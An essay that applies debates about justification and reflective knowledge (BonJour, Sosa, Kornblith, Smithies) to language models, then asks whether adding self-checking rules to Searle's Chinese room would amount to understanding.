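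BonJour thinks Norman's belief is unjustified and so isn't knowledge. In his view, people have a duty to examine their beliefs critically, and if Norman did so, he would find no reason to trust this one. It wouldn't help if Norman believed he was clairvoyant, because he has no reason to believe that either.

Internalists like BonJour hold that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of, such as evidence. Reliabilists disagree. For Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, a belief's justification depends on whether the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs (Hila, 2024, quotes his definition in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*). Sight and memory justify beliefs because they are usually right, and the believer doesn't have to know that they are. By this standard Norman's belief seems justified, which internalists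 take as a reason to reject the standard.

Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has a similar problem. In the passage that *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* (2022) quotes, an experimental surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer, connected to a tiny computer, in Truetemp's head. Truetemp doesn't notice the sensor, but the device makes him think of the current temperature. His beliefs about the temperature are reliably true, but he has no idea where they come from, and Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know the temperature. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* mention that David Armstrong, an early opponent of internalism, had used a thermometer reading as a model for knowledge. Lehrer puts the thermometer inside a person and asks whether that person knows the temperature.

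Some philosophers accept the verdict on Truetemp but explain it without internalism. The blog post *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010) quotes Alvin Plantinga's explanation. Truetemp presumably thinks he is built like other people, none of whom can sense the exact temperature, and everyone he tells about his ability scoffs or smiles. He therefore has evidence against his own beliefs, which Plantinga calls a defeater. This may be right about Truetemp, but it doesn't apply to Norman, since BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence either way. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* argues instead that Truetemp's beliefs don't come from any intellectual virtue, whether that means a reliable ability or a good habit of inquiry.

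Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, questions the verdict itself, arguing that BonJour's cases wrongly assume that one can easily separate how things seem to a person from that person's psychological processes. A new sense would normally take a long time to develop and to fit in with the others. If a surgeon had to arrange all that, Truetemp's beliefs might no longer seem so strange to him or to the reader.

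People's reactions to the case are also unstable. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found in *The instability of philosophical intuitions* that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature right after reading about a clear case of knowledge. A theory of knowledge shouldn't depend heavily on a reaction that changes with the order of the examples.

### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

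Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge offers a compromise between internalists and reliabilists. Norman could have animal knowledge of where the President is, because he is right through a reliable ability, but lack reflective knowledge, because he has no well-founded view of that ability. The two sides would then be describing different kinds of knowledge. But Smithies points out that Sosa doesn't think a human being with the power of reason ever has merely animal knowledge. Smithies therefore suggests imagining Norman as a clairvoyant child or animal.

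In *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, Carter and McKenna explain how Sosa's account developed. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. A skilful shot that one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back on target is accurate and adroit but not apt. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

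Sosa's account of reflective knowledge has changed more. He first required some understanding of how the belief came about and how it fits with the person's other beliefs. Later he sometimes wrote as if reflective knowledge were just animal knowledge that one has animal knowledge. Kornblith objected that this was only animal knowledge "twice over". In Sosa's latest version, the higher competence must also guide the belief. A skilled archer may choose her shots by flipping a coin, or she may shoot only when she can tell that she is likely to hit. Sosa says that people whose beliefs are guided in the second way know "full well".

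Sosa uses the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge to explain why someone can be right through skill and still seem not to know. Barney looks at a real barn and believes it's a barn, but most of the "barns" in the area are painted fronts that would have fooled him. Sosa grants him animal knowledge, because his eyesight is good and the barn is real, but not reflective knowledge. Kornblith thinks this is inconsistent, since Barney's luck in stopping at a real barn should rule out both kinds of knowledge or neither. Carter and McKenna reply that Barney's eyesight only has to work in the conditions he is actually in, whereas the higher competence needed for reflective knowledge has to distinguish good conditions from bad ones, which Barney can't do here.

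### The regress of endorsements

Kornblith's first argument is against anyone who, like BonJour, requires reflection for justified belief. Suppose Norman's belief about the President is justified only if he reflects on it and concludes that he has good reasons for it. That conclusion is a second-order belief, and it can justify the first belief only if it is itself justified. By the same rule, Norman must then have reflected on it too and found good reasons for it, and so on without end. Nobody can complete the series, so on this view nobody has any justified beliefs. Kornblith argues in the same way that a thinker who needed a belief about every step of an inference would never reach a conclusion.

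Even without the regress, BonJour's requirement would leave young children and animals with no knowledge, and adults with very little, because adults form most of their beliefs without reflecting.

Smithies thinks the ability to reflect is neither sufficient nor necessary for a justified belief. Norman might be able to reflect but not bother, and the unused ability wouldn't justify his belief. A child who sees a dog can be justified in believing it's there without being able to reflect at all.

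Smithies proposes that a belief is justified if it would survive ideal reflection. He imagines an idealised version of the believer who has the same evidence but can reflect perfectly and without limit. The child's belief would survive because the child can see the dog, but Norman's wouldn't, because his ideal counterpart would find nothing to support it. Nobody has to carry out the reflection, so the regress doesn't start. Chudnoff (2015) makes a similar proposal in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*. Someone who believes there is a hand in front of her because she sees it has good reason to think her belief is well supported, even if she never has that second thought.

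Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, replies that this is no longer a theory about reflection. Physicists often ignore friction when they study a ball rolling down a slope, because it makes little difference, but they couldn't ignore gravity and still explain why the ball rolls. Kornblith thinks Smithies has left out something as essential as gravity, since ideal reflection has almost nothing to do with what people do when they reflect. He also imagines a universe in which no creature capable of reflection ever evolved. Smithies would have to say that animals there have beliefs justified by a process that never occurs.

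Kornblith seems right that actual reflection plays no role in Smithies's theory. That may not trouble Smithies, who wants reflection only to define the standard for justified belief. But it means his theory gives no special credit to a person or machine for checking a belief.

### Whether reflection makes people more reliable

Kornblith's second argument is against the more modest claim that reflection improves beliefs even if it isn't required. Chudnoff sets it out in four steps:

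1. Beliefs that survive reflection are better than other beliefs only if reflection makes them more reliable.
2. Reflection makes them more reliable only if reflection is itself reliable.
3. Reflection is reliable only if people can reliably tell why they hold their beliefs.
4. Psychology shows that they can't.

Ambardekar describes much of the evidence in *On the Epistemic Value of Reflection*. In a 1977 experiment, shoppers chose the rightmost stockings in a display four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they mentioned the knit, weave or workmanship, but never the position. In a 1931 experiment, people who solved a problem with a hint said that the solution had just dawned on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly described carrying a 1 that it hadn't carried.

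Other studies suggest that reflection often leaves a belief unchanged or makes it harder to revise. People remember evidence for their views better than evidence against them, and look harder for flaws in the opposing evidence. Kornblith concludes that in many cases reflection is "an exercise in self-congratulation".

Smithies, by contrast, cites evidence that reflection helps. In one study, people did better on a puzzle that involves moving discs between pegs when they had to explain each move aloud. In another, thinking carefully about donations reduced people's tendency to give more to a particular named victim than to victims described by statistics. But according to Carter and McKenna, deliberation stopped people from giving extra to the named victim without making them give more to the others, so it isn't clear that their judgments became more accurate. They conclude that reflection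 sometimes helps, but that the evidence doesn't show whether it helps in general. Kornblith also accepts that reflection is sometimes reliable.

The weakest step in his argument is the claim that reflection requires people to know why they hold their beliefs. Ambardekar describes a detective who believes that the butler is the murderer, but who may be quite wrong about what led him to suspect the butler. The detective can still go through the evidence again, notice that a businessman planted some of it to frame the butler, and change his mind. To do this, he has to ask what the evidence supports rather than where his belief came from.

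In *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, Perrine makes the same point with a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice an odd noise and take the car to a mechanic. Likewise, someone who can't observe her own mental processes can notice that a friend's stories keep turning out false, or that her two newspapers contradict each other. By the same reasoning, a language model can check its answers well even if it gives a poor account of its own processing.

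Ambardekar mainly objects that Kornblith's evidence is about people who reflect alone. People are poor at finding faults in their own arguments but much better at finding them in other people's. In one study, researchers tried to trick participants into thinking that their own arguments were someone else's. More than half of those who were fooled rejected the arguments, and they were more likely to reject invalid arguments than valid ones.

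Groups can also do much better than individuals on problems with a definite answer. One well-known question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. Most people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. According to one account that Ambardekar cites, 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, whereas no one working in a group of three or more does. Those results seem almost too good, but groups also do far better on a standard logic puzzle. Usually at least one member sees the answer and persuades the rest.

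Ambardekar doesn't claim that reflection among several people is reliable overall. On politics and religion, opposing arguments sometimes make people hold their views more firmly. The case for group reflection also applies only partly to AI. Hiding who wrote an argument made people more critical of it, but models that judged medical images still favoured their own wrong answers when nobody told them whose answers they were. A different model would be a closer counterpart to a second person, provided it makes different errors.

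### Whether reflective knowledge is a different achievement

If reflection doesn't reliably make beliefs more accurate, Sosa needs another reason to rank reflective knowledge above animal knowledge. Kornblith says that being able to define two kinds of knowledge doesn't make the distinction worth drawing. For example, anyone could distinguish knowledge acquired on even-numbered days of the month from knowledge acquired on odd-numbered days. He also imagines "consultative knowledge", which people have after checking something with their friends. Consulting friends can be useful, but nobody thinks it produces a separate kind of knowledge.

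Perrine answers that reflective knowledge involves a different general skill. Carter and McKenna share his conclusion but think this argument proves too much, since consulting friends well is also a skill. They rely more on Sosa's latest account, in which a higher competence guides the belief. Sosa writes that gaining knowledge without reflection is "like lucking into some benefit in the dark", and Carter and McKenna agree that success through one's own guidance is worth more because the believer deserves more credit for it. They also think the distinction between animal and reflective knowledge helps answer scepticism. A person who is awake might easily have been dreaming, so by a strict standard she may not know she is awake, but Sosa can say she still has animal knowledge of what she sees.

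Kornblith replies by imagining a being that is as reliable as possible and never reflects. He sees nothing missing from its knowledge. Carter and McKenna object that it would not know many truths about itself, and would perhaps lack understanding as well. The first objection shows only that the being knows fewer things, not that it knows anything less well, which is what Sosa needs to show.

Perrine tries to show that reliability isn't the only thing that makes a single belief better. Suppose one person reads the time from an ordinary working clock. Another reads it from a far more reliable model that happens to have stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Both are right, but only the first knows the time, even though her clock is the less reliable kind. This does show that something besides reliability matters. But the second person lacks knowledge because the belief is true only by luck,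 and the first person's belief avoids that problem without her reflecting on anything.

Perrine also argues, more convincingly, that seeing how one's beliefs fit together can expose contradictions, improve explanations and help to persuade others. When the telescope was new, an astronomer who saw reliably through it couldn't have convinced sceptical colleagues without explaining why they should trust it. But these benefits mostly belong to a whole set of beliefs or to a community.

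### Two equally accurate models

Suppose two language models answer the same 1,000 questions, half on history and half on chemistry, and give identical answers. Each gets 480 history questions and 320 chemistry questions right. The second model also reports, correctly, that it is right 96% of the time on history and 64% on chemistry. Neither can decline a question. Assume for now that models can have beliefs. The table applies each position to the history answers.

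| Position | What it grants the second model |
|---|---|
| Goldman's reliabilism | No better knowledge of history, but some extra knowledge about itself |
| BonJour's internalism | Possibly justified answers, where the first model has none, if it has good reason to trust its reports and relies on them |
| Smithies | More evidence, which could help an answer survive ideal reflection, but no credit for reflecting |
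| Sosa's early account | Reflective knowledge, if it also has some understanding of how it reaches its answers |
| Sosa's latest account | Only animal knowledge, as long as its reports don't guide its answers |
| Kornblith | The same as reliabilism, unless the reports make its answers more reliable |

The second model might be another Norman. Its percentages might come from a signal in its activations that happens to be accurate but that it has no reason to trust. If so, it would be in the same position about its own reliability as Norman is about the President's whereabouts, and BonJour should say that its reports justify nothing. A record of answers that someone else had marked would be better evidence, though the model would need a reason to trust the record too. It couldn't get that reason by marking its own answers, just as Roxanne couldn't test her gauge against itself.

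A marked record could also help counter evidence that a model is unreliable. A model's training text probably includes many warnings that language models make things up. If so, the first model is in Truetemp's position as Plantinga describes it, with evidence against its own answers and nothing to counter it. The second model's record could serve as evidence that the warnings don't apply to its history answers.

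Suppose the second model can now decline questions, and it uses its percentages to decline all the chemistry ones. The first model's developer installs a filter that blocks chemistry questions. Both models answer only the 500 history questions, and each gets 480 right. On Sosa's latest account, the second model knows the answers full well because its own competence guided its choice of questions. The first model is like an archer whose coach tells her when to shoot, because the filter chose its questions. Kornblith would say that the two models have the same knowledge of history.

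In practice the two models would soon differ. If users started asking about biology, the second model might correctly judge its accuracy there, while the filter would let everything through. But reliabilists can recognise this advantage as easily as Sosa can, because it lies in separating right answers from wrong ones. Sosa's additional claim is about credit, and it would hold even if no such difference ever appeared. That claim gives a user who wants correct answers no reason to prefer either model.

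### Whether models know anything

Hila applies Sosa's distinction to real models and concludes that they have something like animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. Someone can accept that there are different sizes of infinity because mathematicians say so, or can follow the proof and see why the claim is true. In Hila's view, only the second person has reflective knowledge. Hila likens language models to the first person and describes them as "reliable transmission mechanisms of already well-reasoned information". Hila argues that they lack reflective knowledge because they depend on data that people select and can't weigh evidence for themselves, and because they have no access to the grounds of what they say.

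Hila's first reason now looks too strong. OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 included proofs of results nobody had established before, so the model can't simply have passed on conclusions that people had already justified. The second reason has more support, because models often give inaccurate accounts of their own processing. But models have some information about how likely they are to be right. If reflective knowledge means being able to produce and check the reasons for a conclusion, a model that writes a proof and finds the flaws in it seems to meet part of the standard. Hila would probably answer that the model must also understand those reasons.

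Hila accepts that people also take most of their beliefs on trust, as an engineer does when she uses an equation she has never proved. Such trust is reasonable because someone else has examined the grounds for the belief. Hila worries most that if people rely on models instead of working things out, fewer of them will examine those grounds.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 100 philosophers and computer scientists on whether the language models of the time, those of GPT-4's generation, knew things. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Larger shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that a model could have knowledge in theory. Some of the difference between the two professions may come from what each means by "know".

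## The Chinese room with rules for checking: is self-monitoring enough for understanding?

A model that can write a proof and find the flaws in it may still not understand what it has written. The Chinese room is the best-known argument that a computer could answer questions perfectly without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, aimed it at programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Supporters claimed that the computer literally understood the story, a view Searle calls strong AI.

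Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the symbols only by their shapes. A rulebook in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives. He doesn't know that the people outside call these papers a story, questions and answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories. Both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

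The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives any system running it an understanding of Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out:

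1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they respond to the shapes of symbols and not to their meanings.
2. Human minds have contents that mean something.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes isn't enough by itself to produce meaning.
4. So a program isn't enough by itself to produce a mind.

The Chinese room is there to support the third step.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker can ask the room to add or multiply any numbers, so the rulebook must contain a method of calculating, not just a list of replies. Block's lookup table could store every reply in advance only because its conversations lasted no more than an hour.

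### A second rulebook

Suppose the man gets a second rulebook, also in English, for checking his replies. Following it, he keeps a copy of every reply and compares each new one with the earlier ones. If certain combinations of shapes appear, he puts a red mark on the new reply and rewrites it using a different chapter of the first book. If the new version also gets a mark, he adds symbols that mean "I'm not sure", though he doesn't know what they mean.

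Someone asks the room for 47 + 38, and the man writes the Chinese numerals for 75. Following the second book, he works backwards from that reply. The shapes he gets don't match the ones in the question, so he marks the reply, starts again and hands out the numerals for 85. This is a real check, with both monitoring (he detects the mismatch) and control (he replaces the reply).

Yet the man understands no more Chinese than before. The checking rules also pick out symbols by shape, and if following such rules isn't enough for understanding, following more of them isn't enough either. The two rulebooks could be combined into one, which would be just another program. The original rulebook must already have contained checking rules, because native speakers catch their own slips and can answer "Are you sure?", and the man couldn't pass for one unless the book covered both.

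This argument has a gap if it infers that the two books together can't provide meaning merely from the fact that neither does alone. Flour and water make dough, though neither is dough by itself. To close the gap, Searle needs his general claim that no set of formal rules is enough for understanding, and the second book provides no new evidence for that claim. Anyone who thinks the first book might produce understanding can think the same of both together.

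The man can learn from the marks which replies are likely to be right. Suppose that the first book produces 800 right replies out of 1,000, and that he marks 150 of the 200 wrong replies and 40 of the right ones. Of the 810 unmarked replies, 760 are right, or 94%. Of the 190 marked replies, 40 are right, or 21%. If someone told him these figures in English, he could estimate how likely each reply was to be right without knowing what any of them said. His estimates would be well calibrated and good at separating right replies from wrong ones.

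### Whether the whole room understands

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system does, which includes him, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

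This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's reply that parts of the brain solve equations that help people catch cricket balls, although few catchers could solve them on paper. David Cole argues that the running program might create a mind distinct from the man's. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't describe Searle, and any beliefs and memories they express will be those of some other character.

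Searle replies that whatever part of him handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also complains that the systems reply assumes the system understands and offers no reason except its behaviour. But his own case rests on the intuition that the system doesn't understand, and critics doubt that intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light, and a man turning pages may be too slow for anyone to recognise understanding in what he does.

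Rules for checking slightly strengthen Cole's version of the reply. Without them, the room's answers might describe a speaker who is 160 cm tall on Monday and 175 cm tall on Friday. With them, the answers would be consistent over time, as one would expect from a single mind with its own memories. However, a hotel's booking system also checks for consistency when it blocks double bookings, and nobody thinks it understands what a guest is.

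Searle also worries that the systems reply may imply that stomachs understand things, since at some level of description they process information. Checking doesn't remove this worry either, because a stomach regulates itself, producing less acid when its contents are acidic enough.

### Cameras, dictionaries and contact with the world

The robot reply is that, although a computer shut in a room can't understand Chinese, one with a body might. A robot with a camera and arms could learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Searle answers by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees them only as more shapes.

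Searle adds that the robot reply gives up strong AI anyway, because it makes understanding depend on causal links with the world as well as a program. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a robot couldn't understand. Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a man sitting in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between camera and symbols, which leaves open whether another kind would work.

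In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad restated the difficulty as the symbol-grounding problem. Van Duijn and colleagues describe how he compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each word leads only to more words, so at some point a symbol has to connect with something outside the language, such as a perception.

Rules that check replies only against other replies can expose a contradiction, but, like comparisons between dictionary entries, they can't show what any word refers to. A robot could do better by checking its replies against its camera. If it said that the cup was on the left and the camera showed it on the right, it could withdraw the reply, and repeated corrections might keep its word "cup" tied to cups. On Harnad's view, such checks could contribute to meaning, but only because they involve contact with cups.

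In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), Bender and Koller claimed that a model can't intend to refer to bats or briefcases because it has no independent causal contact with them. The usual response is that people often refer to things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Aristotle, but people can talk about him by using the name as others use it.

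Many current models also take images as input. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that this gives them the connection that Searle said was missing, since a model can identify an apple when a user points a phone at it. But Searle had already considered the robot reply, which puts the computer in a robot with a television camera. On his view, a man doing the computer's work in the robot's head would treat the picture of the apple as more shapes. Better image recognition is therefore relevant evidence only for someone who accepts the robot reply.

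### Self-monitoring as part of the right organisation

Functionalists define mental states by what they do rather than what they're made of. On their view, a state counts as the belief that it's raining if it has the right causes, such as the sight of rain, and the right effects, such as picking up an umbrella. If understanding depends on a certain organisation of such states, self-monitoring could be part of that organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec goes further, holding that the ability to attribute thoughts to oneself is central to consciousness and that a suitably programmed computer could have it.

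Functionalists often object that Searle confuses a program with a computer running it. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, nothing purely formal is enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. A checking rule likewise does nothing until a machine runs it, and then it stops one reply and starts another. Searle accepts that running programs have effects, but says that a program's formal properties only bring about its next step. He adds that this happens just as well in a system of water pipes, which he thinks obviously understands nothing.

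In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim gives self-monitoring a more definite role by making self-modelling one of three dimensions of understanding. The structural dimension is how far a system's internal states reflect relations in the world. The self-modelling dimension is how far its reports about its own states depend on those states. The phenomenal dimension is whether it has subjective experience. Kim thinks the Chinese room seems so clearly to lack understanding because it scores close to zero on the first two, even though the man inside is conscious.

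For the structural dimension, Kim cites a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the eight-by-eight grid without ever being shown a board. Nonzero illustrates a similar idea with a map of words. If the axes are deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might sit at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is then about 3 units from the scorpion and 7 from the tiger. A language model builds a map like this with thousands of dimensions, in which words with similar meanings usually end up close together.

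Whether such a map contains meanings depends partly on definitions. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses "syntax" for all relations among a system's own symbols and "semantics" only for relations between those symbols and the world. By that definition, the distances on the map are syntax. Kim also accepts that tracking the structure of the world may not amount to understanding it, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

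Searle's rulebook would probably capture some structure, though Kim claims otherwise. A rulebook that works for sums of any numbers must in some way reflect how numbers are related. Searle allowed his opponents the best program they could write, with as much structure as they like.

The second rulebook is relevant to Kim's self-modelling dimension. Kim suggests that if the man began to report accurately that he was processing something about emotions, it would seem less obvious that he understood nothing. That depends on the language of the report. A rule could tell him to write the Chinese for "I am processing something about emotions" whenever certain shapes appear, and he would understand that sentence no better than the others. If the book instead labelled those shapes "emotions" in English, he would learn a little about what they mean, but only because he already understands English.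 The experiments on inserted concepts show that some of a model's reports depend on its internal states, but not whether the model understands the words it uses to report them.

The human brain has the most complete self-monitoring organisation known, so a functionalist might propose copying it. In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker, including whatever lets the speaker notice a slip of the tongue. Searle replaces the program with a man opening and closing valves in a vast set of pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. The Churchlands answer that no single neuron understands English either, although the whole brain does.

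Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing a patient's neurons with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right that programming such chips isn't enough for understanding, the patient would presumably go on speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Her self-checks would keep working, and she would still insist that she understood every word. Functionalists find this so hard to believe that they count it against Searle. Those who accept it must conclude that self-monitoring can't even detect whether understanding is present.

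Asking a language model whether it understands is no help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes asking ChatGPT in 2024 whether it understood English words. It answered yes, but when the questions turned to Searle's argument, it answered that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence, because its training text contains both opinions.

### Not enough, not needed, or no use at all

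Searle concludes from the Chinese room that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding. He adds that the example suggests, but certainly doesn't demonstrate, that the program is irrelevant to understanding. People who say that "checking is just more symbol shuffling" often conflate three claims about self-monitoring that should be distinguished just as carefully.

The room supports at most the claim that self-monitoring isn't enough for understanding, and only for people who agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Simpler examples also support this claim. In *Doing and Feeling*, a published exchange with a GPT model, Harnad notes that everything from burglar alarms to language models can detect and report its own internal states. He is arguing that monitoring isn't feeling, but the example also applies to understanding, because an alarm that reports its own low battery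 doesn't understand what a battery is. Functionalists can agree, because they think self-monitoring is at most one part of what understanding requires.

To show that self-monitoring isn't necessary for understanding, one would need a case of understanding without it. The Chinese room isn't such a case, because by Searle's account nothing in it understands Chinese. Kim mentions skilled chess players who take in a position at a glance but can't explain their judgment. They show that a person can understand without being able to put the reasons into words, but such a player may still feel more sure of one move than another, which is a form of monitoring. Young children and animals aren't clear cases either, since psychologists have found simple monitoring in both.

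The room also doesn't show that self-monitoring contributes nothing to understanding. If the room lacks something else that understanding requires, such as contact with the world, adding checks might make no difference there but a great deal of difference in a system that has it. A reader who never notices when one paragraph of a story contradicts the one before it seems to understand the story less well than a reader who does.

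An experiment could test this for anyone willing to say which abilities understanding involves. Researchers could build two models that differ only in whether they monitor their own answers, then test whether each can use a new word in unfamiliar sentences, say what follows from a claim, and withdraw conclusions that depended on a claim later found to be false. They would have to separate the effect of checking from the effect of learning to check, because the learning alone can improve a model. A functionalist could learn a lot from the results, but Searle could accept any of them without changing his view, because he already grants that the room behaves exactly like someone who understands.

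### What the words mean, and to whom

Some recent arguments are about whether a model's words mean anything, which may be a different question from whether the model understands them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the words are meaningless because a speaker's intentions fix what words mean, and models don't have the right intentions. They start with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window", which is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depending on which the speaker had in mind. They then extend the point to all words, since any string of sounds could have meant something else in another language.

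They accept that a speaker can sometimes borrow a meaning. If Sita overhears the sentence and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant, even if she doesn't know which kind of bat that was. But they think such cases are rare, so models can't get all their meanings this way.

If a model checked its sentence and added, "I mean the animal," Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the added sentence is meaningless for the same reason as the first. Evidence from inside the model would be better. If one pattern of activity went with the animal and another with the equipment, and changing the pattern changed whether the model next suggested calling a wildlife rescuer, then something in the model would determine which reading it used. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that this was an intention, but they would have to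 explain what it lacked.

Emma Borg reached the opposite conclusion about meaning in 2025. As Kim describes her argument, a model's outputs are meaningful because they defer to the way people already use the words. She distinguishes this from the ability to give words meaning in the first place, and suggests that it may make no sense to speak of models as understanding. If she is right, the room's note "I'm not sure" has its ordinary meaning, and its corrections are meaningful too, even if nothing in the room understands them. Studies of whether a model's word use follows changes in human usage could support the idea that it defers to people, but they wouldn't show that it understands.

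*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) places the deciding factor outside the model, in the conditions under which its audience attributes meaning to its words. On this view, self-monitoring inside the model matters only if it affects how people take its replies. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give an example that counts against letting the audience decide. Sita mistakes a sports bat stuck in the window for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. The example is persuasive about Sita, but it may not apply to a system that has no intentions for an audience to misread.

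Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough for understanding. He imagines someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but doesn't know what the signs mean. A copier could also proofread the work, notice a missing stroke and redraw the sign. Like the room with a checking book, this everyday case shows self-monitoring without understanding, but it avoids doubts about what a strange machine might understand.

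The example shows that a conscious person can handle particular symbols without understanding them. The copier understands many other things, so the example doesn't show that a conscious system could lack meaning altogether.

Krzanowski says that a system that understands is committed to what it says, responds to reasons and can in principle recognise its own mistakes. If so, understanding includes some kind of self-monitoring, but the monitoring has to detect when a statement is wrong about the world, not just when a string of symbols breaks a rule. He thinks current language models are not committed to what they say, but he allows that a complex enough organisation might in theory produce such commitment. If a model gave up a claim and everything it had inferred from it, that would be some evidence of commitment, whereas changing only the sentence someone had challenged would be evidence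 against it.

*Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that consciousness isn't necessary for understanding, and that Searle fails to distinguish competence with meanings from conscious awareness of them. This is compatible with Krzanowski's claim that consciousness isn't sufficient for understanding. Searle's later writings describe the room as an argument about consciousness. Nonzero's claim that the 1980 paper never mentions the subject isn't quite true, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. If understanding requires experience, evidence about self-monitoring won't settle whether a model understands unless someone first shows that monitoring produces experience.

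### Why better answers don't settle it

Checking could make the room much more accurate. Suppose that when the man rewrites the 190 marked replies, he corrects 120 of the 150 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 40 right ones. The number of right replies rises from 800 to 916 out of 1,000. This is no evidence against Searle, who assumed from the beginning that the man's answers were as good as a native speaker's. If perfect answers wouldn't show that the room understands, this improvement can't either. People who think that good enough behaviour is all anyone can ask for will see it as progress towards understanding, but they disagree with Searle about what understanding is.

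The improvement doesn't depend on anything in the room understanding Chinese. A clinic that sent in 1,000 questions about medicines would get 84 wrong answers instead of 200. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs are strictly meaningless, but they still hold that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. Doctors rely on thermometers in the same way, without assuming that thermometers understand fever.

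Rapaport points out that neither processing language nor understanding it guarantees truth. Predicting the next word doesn't either, since people may well write "pigs fly" more often than "pigs walk". A native speaker who understood every question could get more of them wrong than the man with two rulebooks, so the clinic would have to check a sample of the answers from either one.
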